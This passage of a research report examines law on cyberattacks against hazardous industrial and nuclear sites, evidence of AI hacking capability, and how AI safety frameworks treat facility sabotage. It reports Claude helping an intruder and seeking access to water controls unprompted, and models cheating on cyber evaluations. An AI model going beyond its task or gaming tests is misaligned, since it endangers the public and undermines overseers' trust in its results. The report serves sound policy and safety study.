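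Russia, Ukraine, China and nearly all of Europe have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Article 56 applies only when both sides are parties, so it does not govern the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Britain declared when it joined that it could not promise absolute protection to sites that might contribute to an enemy's war effort.

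The United States has opposed Article 56 for decades. A State Department lawyer explained in 1987 that the military wanted to keep the option of striking a nuclear or hydroelectric station as part of an enemy's power grid.

States that have not joined must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally observe and accept as binding. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are all customary, and the United States accepts them. The absolute prohibition in Article 56 probably is not customary, and even the ICRC does not claim it is. The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires only "particular care" in attacks on dams and nuclear power stations. In the first article of the Lieber Institute series, Schmitt concludes that this duty probably exists but doubts that it adds much, because an attacker who took reasonable care would already have considered the risk of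 a release. The US military's Law of War Manual applies the ordinary rules to any installation containing dangerous forces, so American doctrine seems to give a chlorine store much the same protection as a reactor.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. Article 56 did not apply, both because none of the three states had joined the protocol and because the enrichment plants were not power stations. That September, Iran proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities at the IAEA's annual conference, then withdrew it before a vote.

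ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, cites reports of "black rain" over Tehran after strikes on oil facilities as evidence of a gap in how governments manage industrial sites in wartime. The general rules did cover those strikes, but outsiders can seldom tell whether an attacker complied, because compliance depends on what its commanders knew and expected. The ICRC's *Water supplies, gas pipelines, power plants* describes these facilities as civilian infrastructure that fighters must not attack directly. That presumption is right, though military use can change a site's status.

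### When hacking counts as an attack

Most of these rules restrict "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Sending commands to a valve is not obviously violence. The best-known answer comes from the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote for CCDCOE. Jensen (2018) traces the project to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007. The manual is an influential interpretation of existing law, but it does not bind any state.

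Under the manual's Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Hacking a storage tank so that gas escapes over a town is an attack, just as shelling the tank would be, even if the hackers break nothing. CCDCOE's *Scenario 29* describes a hypothetical wartime operation that discharges sewage and industrial waste into a river for three weeks and puts several soldiers in hospital. Those illnesses would make the operation an attack under Rule 92 if the hackers should have expected them.

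Rule 140 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* extends the duty of particular care to cyberattacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Neither this rule nor its equivalent in the 2013 edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, mentions chemical plants.

Lawyers disagree more about operations that disable a system without breaking it. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that loss of function counted as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts. According to Chatham House (2024), a London research institute, the ICRC takes the broader view that disabling a computer network may be an attack if it significantly disrupts essential services, even with no physical damage. On that view, a warring state that locked operators out of a water system could be carrying out an attack. The narrower view would require an expected physical effect, such as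 a flood.

It seems doubtful that NotPetya, the malware that crippled radiation monitoring at the closed Chernobyl plant in 2017, reached the threshold, though Chatham House argues that it probably did. The malware spread through organisations in many countries, and staff at Chernobyl could still measure radiation by hand, so Chatham House's argument depends heavily on the broader view.

Switching off a safety instrumented system (SIS) is a harder case. In the ammonia tank example, releases stayed rare even without the SIS, so an attacker could claim to have expected no harm. This argument fails if the attacker also plans to push the process past its limits, because both steps are part of the same operation. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. This duty should cover dormant malware in an enemy's safety controllers.

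### Is a hacked tank a chemical weapon?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of chemical weapons in peace as well as war. Nearly every state has joined. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither.

Under the convention, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A chemical does not have to be on the convention's lists of named chemicals to count as a weapon, so *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), mentions the criterion alongside those lists.

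Chlorine, for example, is not listed, and waterworks worldwide hold it lawfully. According to Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018), it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, an act of terrorism or any other deliberate attempt to hurt people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2022), which oversees the convention, applied this reasoning when it found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon in Kafr Zeita, Syria, in October 2016.

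If chlorine in an ordinary cylinder can become a weapon, chlorine in a factory tank arguably can too. The definition does not require the attacker to own or move the chemical, and it does not specify whose intention counts.

Under a narrower reading, the owner's intention would decide whether a chemical counts as a weapon. The owner of a fertiliser plant holds its ammonia for peaceful use, and a hacker never possesses it. This reading fits the convention's requirement that states declare and destroy their chemical weapons, which makes little sense for a stock that becomes a weapon only when it is released. Governments also usually discuss strikes on chemical plants under the law of war, not as uses of chemical weapons.

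That last point is good evidence that an incidental release is not a chemical attack, but it doesn't settle whether deliberate poisoning is one. The convention permits military purposes that don't depend on toxicity, such as bombing a refinery to cut off fuel, but someone who empties a tank to poison a town is relying on toxicity. The convention is probably best read as covering deliberate poisoning with a plant's own chemicals, but not a release that is only a side effect. No international court appears to have ruled on this.

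It can be hard to tell whether an attacker meant to release a toxic chemical. Early on 21 March 2022, ammonia leaked from the Sumykhimprom plant in north-eastern Ukraine, affecting areas up to about 2.5 kilometres from the site. The regional governor blamed a Russian airstrike, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ammonia leaks from Sumy chemical plant*. Hours earlier, Russia's defence ministry had claimed that Ukrainian "nationalists" had mined the plant's ammonia and chlorine stores to poison residents, The Moscow Times (2022) reported. A deliberate poisoning like the one Russia alleged would probably have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an airstrike would have done so only if the attackers wanted the gas to escape.

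Ukraine's *Global Response to the Violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (July 2025) accused Russian forces of increasingly using hazardous chemicals and riot control agents in combat. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The accusation concerns chemicals that soldiers bring to the fighting, so it offers little guidance on attacks that release chemicals stored at a plant.

The online course *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not specifically address terrorism. But the convention's members must make the acts it prohibits crimes under their own laws. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the US law narrowly, ruling that it did not cover a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against someone who released toxic gas over a town.

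### Treaties on nuclear sabotage and terrorism

The treaties on crime are clearer for nuclear sites. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dealt mainly with material in international transport until an amendment, agreed in 2005 and in force since 2016, extended it to nuclear facilities. Members must now protect those facilities and make sabotage a crime. Sabotage includes interfering with a facility's operation when the offender intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage through radiation, or knows that this is likely. The definition can cover hacking because it is not limited to physical break-ins.

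The 2005 Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers anyone who uses or damages a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material or risks doing so. The person must intend to kill or seriously injure someone, cause substantial damage, or coerce a person, an organisation or a state. An intruder who disabled a reactor's cooling with any of these aims could be guilty even if staff restored it before any radioactive material escaped.

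No equivalent treaty covers chemical plants. The nearest is the Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997, which covers explosives and any "other lethal device", including one that can kill by releasing toxic chemicals. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that malware, or the hacked plant itself, is such a device. The convention also applies only to attacks on public places, government facilities, public transport, or infrastructure that serves the public. That includes a waterworks but probably not a fertiliser factory, unless the court accepts that gas drifting into the streets is an attack on a public place.

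These three treaties are aimed at criminals and terrorists. They exclude what armed forces do in an armed conflict, and the official acts of military forces in peacetime if other international law covers those acts. The treaties would therefore usually not apply to a military hacker following orders.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which states began signing in October 2025, would avoid the argument over devices because it requires members to make it a crime to break into computers or interfere with them, whatever the computers control. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

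### States at peace and the problem of proof

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual, as Wydra (2025) quotes it, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects are comparable" to those of a non-cyber operation that qualifies as one. A cyberattack that caused a deadly release would almost certainly qualify. A serious enough attack would also be an "armed attack", which gives the victim state a right to defend itself by force. Chatham House lists the United States, Britain, Switzerland and New Zealand among the states that have discussed cyberattacks on nuclear plants in these terms.

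Lesser intrusions may breach the victim state's sovereignty, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* notes that states have not agreed on when operations short of severe destruction do so. The legal status of the shutdowns in the Triton attack is therefore uncertain, since they stopped production but broke nothing. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can breach.

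Voluntary norms, agreed by a UN expert group in 2015 and reaffirmed by all UN members in 2021, are meant to fill some of these gaps. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. The norm covers only operations that are already contrary to a state's obligations under international law, so it adds less than it appears to, but it does give governments agreed language for condemning an intrusion. In July 2025, UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum to continue these discussions.

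A victim state also has to identify the hackers and link them to a government. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, but it is usually responsible for private hackers only if it instructed them or effectively controlled what they did. If CyberAv3ngers is part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as the US government believes, Iran is responsible for the group's actions. It would be harder to hold Russia responsible for a group like the pro-Russian Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, because sharing a government's aims is not enough.

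If investigators can't prove that link, the victim may still be able to rely on the duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Chatham House argues that this duty applies online, although some dispute that it is binding there. The duty requires only that a government do what it reasonably can about operations it knows of or could foresee.

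### One fertiliser plant, three attackers

Suppose hackers break into a privately owned fertiliser plant and cause an ammonia release that kills ten people in the nearest town. The table compares the law for three possible attackers.

| Question | A state at war with the plant's country | A state at peace with it | A private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main law? | Law of war | UN Charter | National criminal law |
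| Could the attack be lawful? | Yes, if the plant was a military objective and the attacker met the rules on proportionality and precautions | Almost certainly not | No |
| Does Article 56 apply? | No, because it does not list chemical plants | No | No |
| Does the chemical weapons ban apply? | Probably, if the aim was to poison people | Probably, if the aim was to poison people | Through national law, if the aim was to poison people |
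| Do the terrorism treaties apply? | Not to its armed forces | Usually not to its armed forces | Perhaps the Terrorist Bombings Convention |
| What is hardest to prove? | What the attackers expected | Which state was responsible | Who the hackers were |

The state at war might have broken no rule, even though ten people died, if the plant supplied an explosives factory and the attackers had good reason to expect a safe shutdown. If they had ignored obvious signs that gas would escape, the attack could be unlawful even if its purpose was military. The state at peace could not justify its attack by the plant's military value, because it had no right to use force.

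The law would be stricter for an attack on a nuclear power station. Two warring states that had both joined Additional Protocol I could not lawfully risk a release that would cause severe civilian losses, unless one of the narrow exceptions applied. The two nuclear conventions would cover an attack by a private group, and any member state where the hackers were found would have to prosecute or extradite them. For the fertiliser plant, prosecutors could bring ordinary charges of murder and computer crime without any treaty. They would have difficulty getting custody of suspects who lived abroad, especially if the suspects' own government had helped them.

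## How capable are AI systems at attacking industrial controls?

AI models can now break into a hardened simulated company network without human help, and one model has completed a simulated attack on industrial controls. There is no public case of an AI system causing a toxic or radioactive release, or helping a person cause one.

The evidence comes from real intrusions, tests on industrial devices, and simulated networks. Intrusions show what attackers use AI for, but investigators see only the traces left behind, and the outcome may depend more on the attacker's skill than on the model's. A test on a device shows whether a model can handle real hardware, though usually only one piece of it. On a simulated network, testers can repeat the same attack many times and compare models, but the results depend on what the simulation leaves out, such as staff who would notice an intruder.

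### What attackers have used AI for

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A) that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in American plants. The attackers were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The chemical industry was among the six sectors they targeted most, along with water, energy, manufacturing, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The targeted PLC models included safety controllers.

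The agencies thought the attackers were refining their tools against particular models and studying their targets in order to cause disruption later. The advisory lists safety incidents as a possible result, but it reports no such incident, no release and no takeover of a safety controller. The intruders in the earlier advisory, AA26-097A, had gone further and switched off shutdown and alarm functions.

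The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial systems. That is plausible, but the advisory doesn't compare the attackers' progress with what they could have done without AI. The scripts also relied on public information, known flaws and weak passwords. The attackers who hit American water systems in July used unsophisticated methods, so AI may so far have increased the number of easy attacks more than it has enabled hard ones.

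The best-documented AI-assisted intrusion took place in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown attacker had been breaking into Mexican government organisations since December with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the intrusions. Dragos then analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) dates the Dragos report to 6 May.

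According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work. While surveying the utility's office network, it found a server connected to the operational technology, recognised that the server might give access to the water system's controls, and looked for a way in. The attacker had not explicitly asked it to look for industrial systems and had shown no earlier interest in them. Claude then tried to log in to the server and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

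Claude gave this attacker some knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked. It also wrote a 17,000-line program and kept improving it during the intrusion, and Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours. But the techniques were already public. The attack also stopped well before anyone could have operated a pump or changed a chemical dose, so it provides no evidence of how well Claude would have handled the controls.

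Other cases like this may have gone unidentified. Investigators could see what Claude did at Monterrey because they recovered so much of the attacker's material. If they had found only a finished script, it might have been hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Claude and one industrial controller

Forescout, a company that sells security products for industrial networks, tested Claude on a real PLC. Jones (2026) reported the results on 1 September in a trade press article, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Forescout's researchers already had a working attack on one controller and wanted to see whether Claude could adapt it to a similar controller. They gave Claude the earlier attack, a copy of the second controller's software, some analysis tools and access to the device.

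Claude ran its own code on the controller, but only with extensive help. A researcher had to steer it away from dead ends, correct its mistakes and supply technical details. The team began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to switch to Opus 4.6 to finish. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of sessions over several days and cost $535.74 in usage fees.

Within the next 12 minutes, Claude produced two programs that made the controller send simple network messages. The researchers then asked for a tool to control the device remotely, and one of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the controller.

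This was a single exercise on one device, with a flaw the researchers already knew about. The controller wasn't connected to an industrial process, and nobody was defending it. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller. An expert guided the model throughout, so the exercise doesn't show what a beginner could achieve.

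Destroying a controller is also very different from causing a release. Losing a controller would normally just stop the plant, whereas an attacker who wanted a release would usually need the controller to keep working and do the wrong thing.

The test probably understates what AI can do now, because Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and newer models are considerably better at hacking in general. In 2025, Forescout tested 50 models on basic vulnerability research, and 55% failed. In a follow-up study this year, all the models did well, according to ITPro's *AI is now a ‘standard part of the attacker toolkit’*.

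Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives newer results from tests on real software and hardware, though not specifically industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

Some earlier evidence suggested that AI could handle industrial material. Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that an AI agent finished in the top ten of a 2025 hacking contest that Dragos ran on simulated industrial environments. This is the developer's own account, and contest puzzles are designed to have solutions.

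### A simulated attack on industrial controls

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can run attacks safely. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 made little progress on an industrial control attack scenario. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

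Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure was not good evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial controls.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model had completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. With only ten attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would matter to a plant owner if an attacker could keep trying without anyone noticing.

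In the Cooling Tower range, the model started with network access, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alert. The range is also a simulation, so a model could succeed without affecting a real process or getting past a relief valve.

Cheating is another reason to treat the success rates with some care. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a mistake in the test may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. On the other hand, AISI limited the computing power for each attempt and thought models would probably do better with more.

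AISI does not appear to have published another result for an industrial range since May. The newest public evidence on simulated industrial attacks therefore predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which have done much better on AISI's tests of office networks.

### Zero Energy, the hardest range so far

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Despite its name, it does not simulate a power plant. Experts spent five months building it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They gave it stronger security than the earlier ranges and did not deliberately leave a way in.

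Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest that it would succeed at least 74% of the time under the same conditions.

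The test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is still a large advance on April, when the best model could only sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their resilience. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had acknowledged that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

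| AISI range | What it simulates | Result | Industrial controls? | Active defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 (May 2026) | No | No |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 (May 2026) | Yes, simulated | No |
| Zero Energy | A hardened research company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 (December 2026) | No | No |

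Zero Energy is relevant to industrial sites because intruders often start in the office network, as the Triton attackers did. The IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower in April would probably not stop GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model seems likely to complete Cooling Tower in more than 3 of 10 attempts, although AISI hasn't published a test of this.

The safeguards that AISI disabled give some protection in public use, but they did not stop the Monterrey attacker from using commercial models. They offer even less protection on open-weight models, because users can download these models and remove the safeguards. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

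If that gap held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's May performance sometime between September and December 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its comparison covered closed models only up to February and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

### Is expertise still a barrier?

Almost everyone agrees that AI makes hacking faster, but people disagree about whether it also gives attackers the specialist knowledge they need to cause physical harm.

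Five US agencies think the barrier to attacking industrial controls is already falling (AA26-231A). Forescout is more cautious about the present but expects the cost and expertise needed to attack industrial devices to fall substantially. General hacking ability has improved fast. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

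Dragos is more sceptical. Its analysts wrote in May that current models provided no new capability specific to industrial systems, and that they had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. But it also concluded from Monterrey that attackers will need less knowledge of OT as the tools improve, so its disagreement with the agencies is partly about timing.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes an older version of the sceptical argument. It predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would reduce failed attacks by advanced attackers without helping less sophisticated ones. Forescout's experiment fits that prediction, since the model needed an expert working with it, but the Monterrey case fits less well. The paper also predates chatbots that could explain an unfamiliar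 system to anyone who asked.

Kaspersky, another security company, thinks attackers who get that far differ mainly in how well they understand the machinery. Its researchers described many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). At one food plant, for example, the attackers changed a controller's credentials and locked the operators out, which took little understanding of the equipment.

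Part of the dispute comes from treating expertise as one thing. An attacker needs different knowledge at each stage, and the evidence on AI gets thinner as the attack gets closer to a release:

| Stage of an attack | Strongest public evidence about AI |
|---|---|
| Take over the office network | GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a simulated one in all 12 runs, without active defenders |
| Find and reach the control system | Claude found a link to one at Monterrey but could not log in; Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial attack 3 times in 10 |
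| Run code on a real controller | Claude did so on one device with extensive expert help |
| Learn how a particular process becomes dangerous | No known public test or confirmed case |
| Get past mechanical protection layers | No known public test or confirmed case |

Models may be able to acquire process knowledge, despite the lack of evidence on this. Companies keep much of their technical documentation on office networks, and models can process it quickly. The Monterrey attacker used GPT models to turn stolen data into organised reports. A model might likewise help an intruder understand engineering documents that would once have required a specialist.

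But documents are often incomplete or out of date, so an attacker still has to test any plan based on them. The Triton attackers gave themselves away by trying their tool on the live plant, and Claude's mistake with the Forescout controller would have been just as easy to notice in a working plant. However cheap the AI is, an attacker who can't practise safely may get only one or two attempts before staff start looking for an intruder.

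Some safeguards are a firmer limit on AI because defeating them requires physical access. A model cannot turn a key switch or weaken the spring in a relief valve, though staff still have to maintain these safeguards. So far, AI has probably done much more to help attackers get into a plant's network than to help them cause a release.

Even so, cheaper break-ins could change the overall risk. With the relief valve's 1 in 100 chance of failure from the ammonia tank example, the yearly rate of releases from attack is:

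attempts per year × chance of defeating the software layers × 0.01

Suppose, using invented figures, that before AI a tank faced one serious attempt in 1,000 years and each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating the software. The release rate would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 per year, or one release in 100 million years, which is a hundredth of the accidental rate in the original example. If AI made attempts ten times as common and ten times as likely to succeed, the rate would rise a hundredfold and match the accidental one.

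At a site without a relief valve, the same increase would start from a much higher rate. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI brings in new attackers, as well as whether it helps skilled ones.

### Using AI to defend the same systems

The ability to find flaws also helps defenders, who can fix them before attackers exploit them. AISI noted in May that defenders had reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Industrial sites may be slow to benefit, though, and an attacker needs to find only one controller that its owner has not updated. The agencies advise owners to test every update before installing it, and a small water utility may have nobody to do that.

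Several British projects use AI for jobs that industrial security teams find slow or risky. Researchers at the University of Warwick have built ICSThreatQA, a chatbot for teams that defend industrial control systems, according to UKRI's *AI chatbot to help cybersecurity teams protect infrastructure*. The chatbot could be useful at sites with few specialists if staff can tell when an answer is wrong.

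The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has developed a tool called Smoke and Mirrors that uses AI to imitate industrial equipment. According to DIGIT, the tool is meant to trick malware into behaving as it would in a real plant, so that analysts can study it safely. The developers' *Update May 2025* (2025) describes malware behaving in ways that reveal its intended effect on an industrial process.

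With such a tool, investigators might have worked out sooner what Triton could do to a safety controller, but they could not have recovered a final stage that the attackers never installed.

Forescout recommends using AI to examine device software and sort through security warnings, while leaving safety-critical decisions to human experts. It also says that if people must approve every defensive action, they may respond too slowly to automated attacks on many devices at once. It suggests that companies decide in advance which responses to automate and how to reverse them.

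Actions taken on a live plant may be impossible to reverse. An AI system that wrongly isolates an office computer causes some inconvenience, but wrongly isolating a controller could stop a process or leave operators without readings. Forescout considers it a more immediate risk that an authorised AI agent will make a mistake on a physical system than that an agent will decide by itself to attack one. This is a reason to let AI read from industrial systems well before letting it change anything.

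Much of the advice in AA26-231A, such as taking controllers off the internet, requires no AI and resembles that in the earlier advisory. These steps work against scripts written by a person or an AI model, and most are cheaper than monitoring a plant for intruders around the clock.

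## Do AI safety frameworks and AI laws count sabotage of a hazardous facility?

A few AI safety frameworks clearly count sabotage of a hazardous facility. The European Union's code of practice for AI, and an OpenAI policy that borrows its wording, define chemical and nuclear risk broadly enough to include a release caused by hacking a plant. Most other company policies probably cover the hacking as a cyberattack but don't mention the release. Anthropic's main safety policy probably doesn't cover this kind of sabotage. California's law may not cover it either if a person directed the attack, depending on what counts as a chemical weapon.

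AI companies' safety policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they do when they find them. Most include capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Companies often define a threshold by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced hacking and autonomous AI behaviour, but companies define their thresholds differently.

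### The texts in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. It is voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers Anthropic's legal obligations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its policy.

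OpenAI also has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's own safety rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. In August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company does not appear to have published it by early December.

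Some texts apply to several companies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publishes shared guidance such as *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

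| Text | Chemical and nuclear scope | Cyber scope | Stated level of harm | Does it count a toxic release caused by hacking a plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Help to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons; no nuclear or radiological threshold | No threshold | "Catastrophic" | Probably excluded |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | CBRN "threats" | "Cyber offense" | Written to meet SB 53 | Unclear; probably as a cyberattack |
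| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Help to create biological or chemical threats; nuclear and radiological risks still under research | Automated attacks on hardened targets | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably, as a cyberattack |
| OpenAI, governance framework | CBRN "attacks or accidents", including release of "weapons or materials" | Large-scale attacks, "including on critical systems" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Included in the definition, but not in the chemical thresholds |
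| Google | "Development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN "threat" | The same for a cyber attack | "Severe", plus a lower "significant" level for CBRN | Unclear as a chemical threat; probably included as a cyberattack |
| Meta | Chemical and biological only | Cybersecurity | "Catastrophic" outcomes | Unclear from the stated scope |
| xAI | Same wording as Google's | Its 2025 safety policy prohibits hacking critical infrastructure | No figure in the CBRN definition | Unclear as a chemical threat; probably included as a cyberattack |
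| EU Code of Practice | CBRN "attacks or accidents" | Large-scale attacks, including on critical infrastructure | No figure | Included |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon | A cyberattack by an AI without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Only if the chemical counts as a weapon or the AI acted without oversight |
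| RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Probably the same answer |
| Frontier Model Forum, cyber report | Outside its subject | "Destructive attacks on critical infrastructure" | No figure | Included as a worst-case cyber outcome |

None of these texts has a separate category for sabotage of a hazardous site, so readers can disagree about whether they leave a gap.

### The case that facility sabotage is missing

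On one reading, the chemical and nuclear categories cover only people who make or acquire weapons, so they exclude someone who releases hazardous material already at a plant.

Anthropic's policy supports this reading best. Its lower chemical threshold applies to an AI that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons. Someone who hacks a chlorine tank arguably deploys the chlorine, but never creates or obtains it. Deliberately poisoning people with a plant's own chlorine probably counts as using a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Anthropic describes its higher threshold in terms of designing, formulating and spreading an agent, so it was probably thinking of weapons programmes.

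Google's wording is broader, because releasing gas from a tank could be the "execution" of a chemical threat even if nobody developed anything. xAI's wording has also become broader. The August version of its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) referred to people developing CBRN or cyber "weapons", but the 2026 version refers to a CBRN "threat". The broader wording may not affect what either company looks for. Google's threshold depends on uplift in "reference scenarios", which the framework does not list. If every chemical scenario starts with someone making a nerve agent, the threshold still won't cover releasing gas from a tank.

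OpenAI's governance framework combines a broad definition with narrow thresholds. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and materials as well as weapons. The framework then sorts models into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the full cycle of making a biological threat without human help. A model that helped someone release ammonia from a tank would not have helped create any chemical, so it could stay in the first tier even if the release killed many people.

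The gap is wider for nuclear sites. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risk as a research area, without the binding thresholds that apply to biological and chemical risk. The reasons given in OpenAI's governance framework are that building a nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment.

Those are good reasons to worry less about someone building a bomb, but they don't apply to sabotage of a reactor, where the fuel is already in place and the hard part is disabling the cooling. OpenAI says it will continue to develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks, so it may still address sabotage.

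In 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. Meta's framework also leaves out radiological and nuclear risk. Google and xAI still include all four kinds of material.

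Other classifications show that sabotage can fit in the CBRN category. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for testing AI agents, has a CBRN category partly based on NATO and EU policies. One entry covers cyber or physical attacks that damage critical infrastructure or "trigger CBRN-related incidents", which is almost exactly the case the company frameworks don't name.

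The omission could be an oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well their frameworks identify risks. The median was 16%, and a framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach only 47%. These low scores make it harder to assume that a company considered this risk and chose to leave it out, although they don't measure coverage of hazardous plants in particular.

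### The case that cyber risk already covers it

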